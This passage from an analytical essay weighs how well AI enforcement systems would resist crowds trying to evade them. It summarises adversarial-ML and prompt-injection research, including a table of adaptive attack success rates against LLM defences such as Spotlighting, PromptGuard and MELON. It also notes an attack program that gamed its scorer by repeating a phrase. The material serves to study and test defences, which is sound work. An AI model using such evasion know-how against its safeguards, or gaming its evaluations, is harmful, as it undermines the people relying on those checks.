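A ruler can also train a model in a way that makes it harder for any group to steer. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, studied differential privacy, a technique meant to protect people by limiting how much a model can reveal about any one of them. At each training step, the software caps how far a single record can move the model and then adds random noise. In experiments on several datasets, this made groups less able to steer the model, and stronger privacy settings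 reduced their influence further. It also made the model somewhat less accurate.

Hardt and colleagues use a simple model of why anyone would join. Let c be the cost of taking part and γ the share of the benefit that people who stay out still enjoy. Joining is worthwhile only if the group's success, S, is greater than c / (1 − γ). If outsiders get half the benefit and taking part costs a fifth of what full success is worth, people should join once success passes 40%. If the risk of prison raises the cost to half, the threshold becomes 100%, and nobody has a reason to join however large the group is. The model leaves out solidarity and anger, which clearly mattered to the women in Iran who uncovered their hair. But it shows how a ruler with no technical way to stop the poisoning might keep the group from forming by making it riskier to join.

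A planted signal protects only the posts that carry it. Once the police work out what the signal is, they can also identify the people using it. The ruler could then delete the posts that carry it from the training data and retrain the classifier, or stop training on public posts.

### Flooding the tip line

Tips can't be frozen in the same way, because they are useful only while fresh. In *Obfuscation* (2015), Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum describe tactics in which people who can't avoid surveillance add misleading or confusing information to it. Physical decoys are one such tactic. Brunton and Nissenbaum list modest aims for these tactics, including buying time, gaining deniability and expressing protest, and don't claim that the tactics permanently defeat a powerful opponent.

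The best-known case of people flooding a police reporting channel happened in Dallas. On 31 May 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, the city's police asked the public to send videos of illegal activity through its iWatch Dallas app. K-pop fans sent clips of singers instead and urged others to do the same. That day the department said the app was temporarily down because of "technical difficulties". It didn't name the clips as the cause, so the link is likely but unproven, and nobody knows how many real videos the police lost.

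In May 2024 Utah's state auditor, John Dougall, opened an online form, as a new law required, for complaints that public bodies were breaking restrictions on transgender people's use of toilets. Within about a week it had received more than 10,000 submissions, and Dougall said none of them seemed legitimate. In 2023 Missouri's attorney general took down a form for complaints about transgender health care after people filled it with jokes and the script of an animated film.

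An anti-abortion group's tip website in Texas also received a flood of false reports in 2021, then lost its hosting company. The company cited its rules on collecting personal information, so the false reports may have contributed little to that loss beyond publicity.

These cases are weak evidence about a dictatorship. The senders risked almost nothing, the officials had prepared only for ordinary use, and floods that failed probably didn't make the news. Most of the entries were jokes, which software can easily remove. Suppose a channel receives 100 true reports and 10,000 false ones, and a filter discards 99% of the false and 5% of the true. That leaves 95 true reports and 100 false ones. At half an hour each, the ruler can check all 195 in about 98 hours.

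Now suppose the false reports are convincing, and the filter catches only half of them. The ruler then has 5,095 reports to check, fewer than 2% of them true, and checking them takes more than 2,500 hours. The harm depends on how many false reports get past the filter, and the raw count that journalists report is a poor guide to that number. In 2020 a person needed several minutes to write a convincing report. A language model can now write thousands, although the ruler can use one to read them.

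Machine-made noise can be easier to spot than its makers expect. Nissenbaum helped create TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides a user's web searches among automatic ones. In 2010, Peddinti and Saxena tested it with ordinary machine-learning software that had access to the user's past searches. The software picked out about half of the real searches and mistook almost none of the automatic ones for real. The ruler could test a flood of generated tips in the same way, and would have years of genuine tips for comparison.

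A ruler can also accept reports only from identified people, much as Iran does with its Nazer app. This makes flooding much harder, but it also discourages informers who want to stay anonymous, so the number of true reports may fall. A tester should therefore measure how many true reports the system acts on per day before the flood, during it, and after each countermeasure.

The test should also count the people the system wrongly punishes. A flood of joke reports may produce none. But if reporting a number plate is enough to trigger an automatic warning or fine, anyone with access can use it against a neighbour, a rival or one of the ruler's own officials. Removing human officers who know the district makes this abuse harder to catch, because they would sometimes recognise a grudge.

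Flooding also works against protesters. Brunton and Nissenbaum give the example of the Russian election protests of December 2011, when thousands of automated Twitter accounts filled the protesters' hashtag with nonsense and insults, making it much harder for them to find one another's messages. A movement that relies on open channels to coordinate may be easier to flood than a police force that can close its own channels.

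## Running a test in which the opponent adapts

In most of the tests described so far, at least one side did not adapt. The snoods at the gate stayed the same while the face software improved for a year, and few of the clothes designed to fool detectors were ever tested against a detector that its engineers had fixed in response. If an AI enforced the rules, people would change tactics when a disguise failed and engineers would change the software when one worked, so a test has to let both sides respond.

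### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a list of known attacks and count how many succeed, but a good score may show only that the developers prepared for such a list, since they often build defences around one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommended adaptive attacks instead. The attacker designs these after the defence is complete, knows how it works, and has to respect only the stated limits.

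Most researchers took this advice, but their attacks were often too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences for machine-learning models from three leading conferences. Almost no papers proposing such defences used adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all 13, and most gave no more protection than an undefended model. The developers of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the 13th didn't reply.

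Tramèr and colleagues needed no new tools to beat the defences they studied. Developers had often tested a defence with an attack that beat an earlier one, without asking what would beat their own. One defence, k-Winners Take All, made a model's answers shift abruptly after tiny changes to a picture. Standard attacks follow the slope of the model's score, which this made useless, but an attacker can instead change the picture and compare the results.

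The same mistake reappeared with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Many of the tests involved prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads while working for someone else. An enforcer that reads tips, or a drone that reads signs, could be open to this attack.

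The table gives results for two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini. The "fixed" columns show how often one standard attack succeeded. The "adaptive" columns show how often a program succeeded when it could try up to 800 versions of an attack and learn from each response. "Ordinary tasks" is the share of normal work that Gemini completed with the defence running.

| Defence | What it does | Gemini, fixed (%) | Gemini, adaptive (%) | Gemini, ordinary tasks (%) | GPT-5 Mini, fixed (%) | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive (%) |
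|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30 | 100 | 74 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28 | 99 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21 | 95 | 73 | 0 | 69 |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a second model | 26 | 94 | 72 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a second model | 28 | 90 | 59 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a second model | 0 | 71 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
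| MELON | Runs the job twice and compares the actions | 0 | 89 | 58 | 0 | 71 |

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the adaptive program succeeded in about half to three quarters of cases. A buyer who relied on the standard attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was safe. PIGuard resisted best on Gemini, but lost nearly half of the ordinary work.

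These figures don't predict how often a crowd would beat a camera, because the attackers got fast feedback and hundreds of attempts without penalty. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that fix the model's plan of action before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack was bound to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defences suit fewer jobs. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks also appears outside text. The patterned clothes did far better against a hardened detector once researchers had computed the patterns for that detector.

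### Fixing the job, the failure and the opponent

The tester first writes down one job and what counts as failing at it. For a banned march, the job might be to fine every participant within 30 days. Each marcher who isn't fined in that time counts as a failure, and so does each fine sent to somebody who wasn't there. If wrongful fines didn't count, the operator could do well by fining the whole neighbourhood.

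People should score the test from their own record of who walked where, because software scores can mislead. One attack program that Nasr and colleagues built learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which didn't show that it had beaten the defence.

The tester then recruits opponents who match the description of the population. An organised movement might be represented by several hundred people, most without technical skill, with a shared budget and a few specialists. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the adaptive program attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. A test with only those three would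 have made the defences look much stronger than they were.

Different teams should receive different amounts of information. One might know only what newspapers have printed about the system, while another gets a copy of the model. The difference between their results estimates how much a leak would weaken the ruler's enforcement. Against MELON running on Llama 3.3, another language model, the adaptive program succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it.

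The people trying to evade the system also need suitable incentives. An employee of the manufacturer may give up too early, and a volunteer who risks nothing may try things that a protester facing prison wouldn't. The organizers can pay them for each successful evasion and deduct money each time the system catches them, though losing money deters people less than prison does. A comparison group should walk past on the same day with bare faces and ordinary clothes, to measure how well the system performs when nobody is evading it.

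### Letting both sides respond

In each round, the opponents try something, see what happens and try again. The feedback they get should resemble what the real population would get. In the competition, people could watch the model's reasoning and actions, whereas a marcher might learn the result from a letter weeks later. A tester can give a second group faster feedback to find out what the population might eventually learn.

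A short test can make a defence look strong by stopping just before the opponents find a weakness. Nasr and colleagues trained an attack program against a defence called Data Sentinel, which at first immediately rejected the program's simple attempts. Midway through training, the program found a few attempts that partly worked, then quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

After each round, the operator sees which evasions worked and may update the system. The tester logs every change, reruns the old evasions and measures clean performance again, since an update may stop a disguise by flagging innocent people. The opponents then attack the new version. *Obfuscated Gradients* calls for researchers to do the same, because results against the old version don't show how the new one will do against people who know what changed.

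Who should respond last in the test depends on the enforcement job. If a machine has to stop people on the spot, the opponents should get the final turn. An operator who can send fines later should also get to run the final software on all the earlier footage.

The test should run for months, and the tester should set the number of rounds in advance. Otherwise the operator can end the test after doing well in a round, or the opponents can ask for another round after doing badly.

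At least one run should remove the human staff, including remote workers who answer the machines' requests for help. Subtracting the staff's interventions from an earlier result isn't enough. If staff stepped in for 4 of every 100 orders, the system could fail on more than 4 without them, because a stuck vehicle might block the next ten orders and opponents might switch to simple disguises that a guard would have noticed. Opponents need several rounds to discover that such disguises work. The machines in this run should be unable to hurt anybody.

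The engineers who update the software are staff too, so a ruler who needs them every month still depends on human cooperation. A second run could allow only updates that the system makes itself.

### What to record

The test report should give the best attack as well as the average, because averages over attempts are particularly misleading. When MELON protected one version of Gemini in the competition, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. Even at 0.4%, 500 independent submissions have an 87% chance of including at least one success. In another pair of challenges, 23.8% of attacks succeeded with PromptGuard, compared with only 9.3% without it. The detector probably didn't help the attackers, since the rate also depends on who takes part and how often they resubmit an attempt that already works.

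| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Robust performance | The share of testers whom the system handled correctly every time, whichever tactic they used, with the number of attempts allowed |
| Cost and time to the first working evasion | Money and hours for every team, including teams that never succeeded |
| How long an evasion lasts | Which old evasions survive each update, and the days until a new one appears |
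| How many people can copy it | The share of untrained volunteers who succeed with the inventor's instructions |
| Human help | Interventions and staff minutes per 100 orders, separately for remote and on-site staff |

*Obfuscated Gradients* recommends finding the best attack for each picture before averaging. The equivalent here is to find the best evasion tactic for each person. Suppose a scarf hides 40 of 100 testers and a hat hides 40, with 15 people in both groups. The system is correct for 60 people against either tactic alone. But 65 people can evade it with at least one of the two, so its robust performance is 35%.

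Leaving out teams that never succeed makes a system look weaker than it is. For Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, Nasr and colleagues report a median of 73.5 attempts until the first success, counting only the scenarios in which the program succeeded. The program succeeded within 800 attempts in 47% of all scenarios, so the median over all scenarios is above 800.

How long an evasion lasts matters as much as whether one exists. If opponents need 10 days after each update to find a new evasion, and engineers need another 20 to fix it, opponents have a working evasion two thirds of the time. Cutting the repair time to 5 days would lower that to a third. The tester shouldn't assume that either interval stays constant, since both sides may get faster or run out of ideas.

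How easily people can copy an evasion method can matter more than how often it works. In a march of 10,000, an outfit that hides its wearer 95% of the time but that only 5% of marchers can obtain would protect 475 people. A scarf that works 30% of the time and that everyone owns would protect 3,000. A tester can learn how easily others can copy a method only by giving the inventor's instructions to people who didn't help invent it.

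### What a run of failures proves

Suppose nobody evades the system in 300 trials. If the trials are independent and the true chance of evasion in each is p, the chance of seeing no evasions is (1 − p)^300, which equals 5% when p is 0.99%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the evasion rate is below about 1%. With n trials and no evasions, the limit is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. If evasion had succeeded in 3 of the 300 trials, the plausible range for the rate would be about 0.2% to 2.9%.

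Repeated attempts by the same people aren't independent. If 10 testers made 30 attempts each, and each tester's method either always works or never does, the test contains only 10 independent results, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. Real tests fall somewhere in between, so a report should give the number of people, distinct tactics and trials.

Even 300 independent trials cover only the tactics people tried, in the proportions they tried them. Suppose one person in 500 would think of a trick that always works. A team of 20 testers has about a 4% chance of including such a person, but a march of 10,000 would include about 20 of them, and the others could copy the trick. The team would need about 1,500 people to have a 95% chance. Giving a smaller team more time, more information or AI models to generate ideas may partly make up for its size, but nobody can calculate by how much. This is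 why Nasr and colleagues argue that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust.

A test can also overstate how well evasion works. When a tester tries many tactics, the most successful may only have been lucky, like the best of the face-software configurations, so the tester should run it again in fresh trials and publish the second figure.

### How official tests compare

American military testing already includes parts of this procedure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems under realistic conditions. Testers must keep a growing set of test data, including unfamiliar examples, secret from the developers. Tests of whether a system survives attack must include evasion and data poisoning. Testers must also evaluate the whole system, including its human operators, and plan new evaluations as the system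 and the threats change.

Keeping test data secret prevents developers from preparing for the exact questions, but the test still doesn't adapt to the system's answers. The manual requires evasion tests but doesn't set a number of attempts, a minimum number of testers or a rule that opponents may try again after an update. It refers to other manuals for parts of the procedure. It also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for them mature. The manual therefore might not cover a robot that relies on a language model to interpret its surroundings.

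Military manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and the department followed it in September with a guidebook for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued a manual on cyber testing this March (Jamison, 2026), but cyber testing covers only some of the ways a population can defeat an enforcer.

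DARPA's SABER programme comes closer to a test against an adaptive opponent. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with drones. A red team, which plays the attacker, tries to slow the vehicle or make the drones fail their missions. It gets a week-long experiment in months one, three, six and nine, starting with existing tools and adding new ones later. It receives no passwords or model weights beforehand. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will receive different amounts of information, to show how much access matters, and must consider several sensors at once.

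DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness as 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C). P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack raises the score. The target is a 40% increase by month nine.

Combining the three values makes the score hard to use for judging the vehicle. With equal weights and all three values at 0.5, the score is 2. The red team could raise it to 2.8 by cutting time and cost to 0.29 each, without slowing the vehicle any more than before. Anyone deciding whether the vehicle could patrol a city would need the three values separately.

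SABER also differs from the test that a ruler's system would need. It sets progress targets for the red team, while the vehicle and drone teams mainly supply existing systems and support the experiments. It excludes disabling the steering without attacking the AI, as well as ordinary jamming and hacking that don't affect the AI, although these could also stop a machine from clearing a blocked road. The programme covers AI that interprets data, but not generative AI. DARPA's attackers will be specialists with professional equipment, so they will probably find technical weaknesses that a crowd would miss, but they can't show how quickly thousands of ordinary people would find and copy a simple one.

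The programme does address a weakness in academic research. According to its call for proposals, most attacks have worked in controlled settings where the attacker has full access to the model, and those results are an upper limit on what would happen in the field. The programme manager's presentation to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), went further, stating that operational AI red-teaming did not exist.

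Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that the defence company BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February and that more may follow. No exercise results appear to be public. If the 24-month schedule started with that contract, the first exercise would end in early 2027 and the second in late 2027. DARPA's *SABER* page still describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown.

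### Signs that a test was too easy

Few published tests will follow the whole procedure, but a reader can often spot the shortcuts from the report alone.

| Error | Sign that betrays it |
|---|---|
| Too few testers | One or two people found most of the evasions, or new tactics were still appearing in the last round |
| Limits too tight | The rules forbid something any marcher could do, such as pulling up a scarf, or a slightly looser limit makes success jump |
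| Only open models tested | The report names models that anyone can download, but not the product and version that the ruler would buy |
| Attacks not adapted | Every attack on the list is older than the defence |
| Test too short | The success rate was still rising when the test ended |
| Unreliable scoring | People who watch the recordings disagree with the software about who got through |
| Hidden human help | Performance changes with the staff on duty, though the software stayed the same |

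Testing only open models may exaggerate the danger, because an attacker who has a model's weights can compute a better disguise than one who faces a closed product. It may also understate the danger, because a police force may have bought a weaker product than the best open model, and the face paint showed how much recognisers can differ.

One inexpensive check can expose several of these errors. The tester sends someone past the camera in a disguise that must defeat the software, such as a box over the whole body for a system that is supposed to recognise faces. If the system still reports the right name, it is using information the test was meant to exclude, or somebody is helping it. If a team's attacks keep failing even after the tester removes every limit on what its members may wear, the team is searching badly for attacks, and its earlier failures are not evidence that the system is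 strong.

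## Setting the required level of robustness

A test measures results such as the share of marchers the system named and the staff time it used. Whether those results are good enough depends on what the ruler wants done. Software that names half of a crowd might frighten many people away from the next march, but a bodyguard who stops half of all attackers would not keep the ruler safe.

### Filling in the requirement

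A testable requirement has the form "the system does job J at level X against population P, after P has had T months to adapt, with at most H humans." For a banned march, J might again be fining participants within 30 days. X might be fining at least half of them, with no more than ten fines for people who weren't there. P could be an organised movement of 10,000 people, T could be twelve months, and H could be 50, including engineers and repair crews.

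A seller who leaves out P, T or H can make a weak system pass by using an easy test, a short test or undisclosed human help.

Evasion measurements then show whether the system reaches X. In the gate study by Petrelli and colleagues, one configuration identified 95% of white volunteers with bare faces and 20% of those wearing the most effective snood. At those rates, if 60% of a march wore that snood, the software would identify 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50% of the marchers, just meeting the requirement. If 95% wore it a year later, the software would identify 24%.

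If a share e of people evade the software, it needs a robust performance of R = (X − (1 − e)C) / e, where X is the overall performance required and C is clean performance. R is 48% when e is 95%. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this requirement, the software would have to correctly identify at least 57 of 100 independent volunteers who try to evade it.

H doesn't have to be zero, because a ruler can hand-pick, pay and watch a small group. Forethought lists coups that needed very few people: 150 soldiers overthrew Gabon's president Léon M'Ba, 60 deposed Christophe Soglo in Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But these soldiers only had to seize a government, and French troops restored M'Ba within days, so the coups are weak evidence of how many people it takes to police a population that rejects its rulers.

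### Ten cameras and one disguise

Suppose each of ten cameras recognises a disguised person with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, all ten miss with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or 11%, so together they catch 89% of disguised people. If a disguise that fools one camera fools them all, they catch only 20%.

Real disguises probably fall between these extremes. The table shows three crowds that would all score 20% in a test with one camera.

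| How the 20% arises | Caught by one camera (%) | Caught by ten cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each camera has a fresh 20% chance with every person | 20 | 89 |
| Each camera has a 38% chance with half the people and a 2% chance with the rest | 20 | 59 |
| All cameras recognise one person in five and never the others | 20 | 20 |

A shared failure, in which one weakness makes many copies of a system fail together, matters more than the average failure rate. For example, if each person passes ten cameras that recognize 20% of people and all fail together, doubling the recognition rate to 40% catches 40% of people. Keeping the rate at 20% but making the errors independent catches 89%.

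A ruler can make errors less correlated by using different models, camera angles and kinds of sensor. The face paint that nearly halved one model's score barely changed another's, so different models sometimes fail on different people. If five models each had a 20% chance of catching someone and their errors were independent, together they would have a 67% chance. But researchers have also computed patterns that fool several detectors at once, so using five products doesn't guarantee independent errors.

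False alarms also accumulate with repeated sightings. With a watchlist of 10,000 names, the London test produced one false alarm per 6,000 passers-by. At that rate, a crowd of 10,000 walking past ten cameras would produce about 17. The ruler could require two matches before acting, which would lower the catch rate from 89% to 62%. This would nearly eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but they aren't, because someone who resembles a wanted man at one camera will resemble him at the next.

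The same reasoning applies to machines that act. Suppose each of a ruler's 1,000 robots is out of order 5% of the time. If they fail independently, about 50 are out on any day, and more than 100 are practically never out at once. If they all run the same software and fail together, the average is still 5%, but the ruler has no robots on about 18 days a year.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers to make coups harder. Buying from several would also protect a ruler's enforcer against shared failures, though the ruler would then depend on more companies. Either way, X should describe the system's worst day, since opponents who find a shared weakness will choose when to use it.

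### More violators than the system can act on

Recognising violators achieves nothing unless the ruler can punish them. If 10,000 people break an order and the ruler can punish only 500, each faces at most a 5% risk of punishment, however good the recognition is. If the system recognises a share r of N violators and the ruler can punish K people, each violator's risk is r or K / N, whichever is smaller. The table applies this to a crowd of 10,000, ignoring false alarms.

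| People the ruler can punish | Risk if the system recognises 20% | Risk if it recognises 60% | Risk if it recognises 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 60% | 95% |

In the top row, better software only gives the ruler a wider choice of whom to punish, and a disguise that reduces recognition from 95% to 20% does the ruler no harm. In the bottom row, the risk of punishment depends only on recognition, so the same disguise saves three people in four from punishment. Robustness therefore becomes important when machines multiply the ruler's capacity to punish.

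How much machines increase enforcement capacity depends on the punishment. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of surveillance, but enforcement also requires punishing people. A bank can collect a fine by computer with almost no labour, while seizing a car or detaining a person still takes people, as the gap between Iran's million text messages and 2,000 confiscated cars suggests.

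A small risk also adds up when people protest repeatedly. Someone who faces an independent 5% risk of punishment every evening has a 64% chance of being punished at least once in 20 evenings. A ruler gets only one chance to punish most participants in a single huge march, but many chances if a smaller group protests every day.

### How people decide to join

The risk to each person depends on how many others join, so people watch one another before deciding. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the share of a group they must see join before they will join too. In his main example, a riot, joining becomes less risky as the crowd grows because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

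He imagined 100 people in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and the riot spreads until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end with a single rioter, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Crowds with a smoother spread of thresholds can tip just as abruptly. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, about 4 people in 100 end up rioting, but if the standard deviation is 13, all 100 do. Nobody can measure a population's thresholds that precisely, so a tester can't predict whether a small failure of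 enforcement will stay small.

A hypothetical example shows how machines change these decisions. Suppose 100,000 people want to protest every evening, and each goes if the risk of punishment is below a personal limit. The limits are spread evenly between 0 and 50%, and everyone calculates the risk by applying the saturation rule to the previous evening's turnout.

| People the ruler can punish | Turnout if the system recognises 60% | Turnout if it recognises 20% |
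|---|---|---|
| 500 | Grows to 99,000 once about 1,000 people come | 99,000 |
| 10,000 | Grows to 72,000 once about 28,000 people come | 72,000 |
| 100,000 | Nobody comes | 60,000 |

When the system recognises 60% of protesters, increasing the ruler's capacity to punish them raises the number who must turn up on the same evening for a protest to sustain itself from about 1,000 to about 28,000. Once the ruler can punish everybody the system recognises, no crowd is large enough, because each person's risk is 60% however many others come. But if disguises reduce recognition to 20%, 60,000 people come even when the ruler's capacity is unlimited.

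The limits in this example are guesses, and the ruler can change people's actual limits. If a harsher penalty halved everyone's limit, the 60,000 would fall to 20,000. So the ruler can make up for weak recognition with crueler penalties, at least among people who weigh the risks this way.

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) explained why rulers misjudge how many people would join the opposition. People who dislike a government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. In his model, they weigh the rewards and punishments for a public stand against the discomfort of pretending to support the government. The rewards for siding with the opposition grow with its apparent size, so a slight surge can lead some people to stop pretending, which leads others to do the same.

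Kuran's examples of unexpected revolutions are France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the movement against the Shah from exile, privately expected him to stay in power. An AI enforcer that frightens people into silence also hides how many of them would evade it, so a ruler who estimates that number in quiet times may be badly wrong.

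Kuran chose revolutions that had succeeded and surprised people, so his cases can't show how often a small surge dies out. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used simulations of many interacting people to test Kuran's explanation of why such cascades are possible but rare. Even a rare event becomes a larger risk over a long reign. If the chance of a cascade were 0.2% a month, the chance of at least one in 20 years would be 38%.

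### Whether facial recognition reduces protest

The best statistical evidence comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared reports of unrest with police purchases of facial recognition software in China's prefectures, administrative areas usually centred on a city. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest led to about 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter, so simply checking whether places with more software had less unrest would be misleading.

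They got around this by using the weather, which the police don't control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder help determine whether a protest breaks out in a given place too. They checked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect where police had already bought more software.

An increase of one standard deviation in police software cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Software and high-resolution cameras bought together cut it by half, according to the researchers' summary, while cameras alone had no effect. Facial recognition bought by other government departments made no significant difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology.

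The estimates are imprecise, and the cut of a quarter is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a cut of about half. In the calculation that includes cameras, places with more equipment also had more unrest in calendar quarters with average weather, perhaps because police in restless places buy more of it. The equipment was associated with less unrest only when the weather favoured protest by at least 0.4 standard deviations more than usual. The study is therefore better evidence that the equipment dampens flare-ups than that it lowers total unrest.

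Beraja and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the software was or how many protesters hid their faces, and they didn't study enforcement without people. Police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying the software, and a larger share of the new recruits got desk jobs, where they could analyse what it produced. The researchers also say they don't credit China's political stability mainly to AI.

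Global Voices' *Seen and silenced* (2026) describes how enforcement deterred one protester in Georgia. Nino, a woman in her forties, protested in Tbilisi over an election she considered rigged and the government's suspension of talks to join the EU. In March 2025 a court summoned her for blocking a road two and a half months earlier. Facial recognition had identified her, and she had to pay 5,000 lari, about €1,620. Five months later she found her bank accounts frozen. She largely stopped protesting because she couldn't afford another fine.

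According to Global Voices, the cameras helped the authorities break the protest movement, which force alone could not do. Beridze (2026), in *Wie russische Überwachungssoftware die georgische Zivilgesellschaft unterdrückt*, a German version of the same investigation, also reports that hundreds of people were still demonstrating every evening after almost 580 days. Enforcement seems to have shrunk the movement without ending it.

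It is unclear how much the cameras contributed. Police detained at least 486 people in November and December 2024, the Public Defender's Office recorded 282 cases of physical abuse, and the government raised the fine for blocking a road from 500 lari to 5,000. Many people may also have grown tired after months of protest.

### Four jobs

Results from deterrence don't apply to every job an AI enforcer might do. The levels in this table are illustrative, and a real assessment would replace them.

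| Job | Time to act | How people can defeat it | Illustrative level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying people afterwards | Months or years | Hide their faces well enough to defeat later software too | Half of the participants |
| Deterring the next protest | Weeks or months, if people believe the threat | Lower the risk to what people will accept | 5% to 20% risk of punishment for each participant |
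| Holding a square tonight | Minutes | Arrive in large numbers, block or overwhelm the machines | 99.4% at each entrance |
| Guarding a leader | Seconds | Succeed once | 99.7% of attempts |

Suppose the square has eight entrances and the ruler wants a 95% chance of keeping all of them closed overnight. If each entrance's chance of staying closed is independent of the others, it must be 99.4%. If it were 95%, the chance that all eight stay closed would be only 66%.

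If each of the eight entrances holds on 95% of nights and they all hold or fail together, the ruler gets 95% of nights without a breach, compared with 66% if they fail independently. But when they do fail together, the whole square opens at once and no machines are left to send as reinforcements. Protesters will also look for the weakest entrance, so an average over the eight is misleading.

Suppose the leader faces 20 serious attempts over a reign. A 95% chance of surviving them all requires the system to stop each one with probability 99.7%. A tester would need about 1,200 independent trials without a failure to show this.

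### The case for modest robustness

The argument that a ruler can manage with a weak system has four premises.

1. The ruler only has to keep enough people at home, and can let some violators go.
2. Some risk of a heavy penalty is enough to keep them there.
3. The ruler can identify people long after the event.
4. The ruler can outlaw disguises, which makes evasion itself dangerous.

Georgia's increase in its protest fine from 500 to 5,000 lari supports the premise about risk. A 5% chance of losing 5,000 lari costs a protester 250 lari on average, the same as a 50% chance of losing 500, so the government could impose the same average cost with a system one tenth as likely to catch protesters. But averages don't capture how people feel about being ordered around. Many Iranian women risked fines and arrest to uncover their hair, and some Georgians kept protesting too.

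OC Media's *Bank accounts seized from over 12 Georgian protesters* supports the premise that identification can wait. Most of the unpaid fines dated back about a year, and some protesters said nobody had told them about theirs. A journalist found that police had fined him while he was reporting, so delay doesn't prevent wrongful punishment. Delay also weakens the threat of a fine if people doubt that the ruler will last. Someone who thinks the government has an even chance of falling within the year should count a fine due at the end of it at half its value. Later software also can't identify someone from footage that shows no part of their face.

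The premise about outlawing disguises is the weakest one for an AI enforcer. Georgia made covering one's face an offence and later a crime, and a protester whom police arrested for it in October 2025 got six days in detention, according to OC Media. Police had to seize him and a court had to sentence him, so the ban made up for the cameras' weakness by relying on the humans whom an AI enforcer is supposed to replace.

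Georgian protesters moved to the pavement after police stopped them from blocking roads, according to OC Media's *Georgian court arrests first protesters for standing on the pavement*. In December 2025 the ruling party rushed through a law requiring them to notify the police before protesting there too, and judges soon sentenced five people to four or five days in detention. A ruler can thus respond to evasion by changing the rules without changing the software, but in this case it took legislators, police and judges.

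### The case for high robustness

The opposite argument holds that a weak system would soon collapse.

1. A working evasion spreads from its inventor to thousands of people.
2. Machines improvise poorly when people do something new.
3. A visible failure draws in people who had stayed at home.
4. With few humans in the system, nobody fills the gap in the meantime.

A ruler can reply to the premise about spreading that fixes spread too. Engineers can update every machine overnight, whereas protesters have to hear about a new method, obtain it and trust it. Some methods also seem hard to copy, because a computed pattern that works can differ only slightly from one that doesn't. The reply is weaker for the simplest methods, since everybody already knows how to put on a scarf or sit down in front of a robot, and an update can't always solve that.

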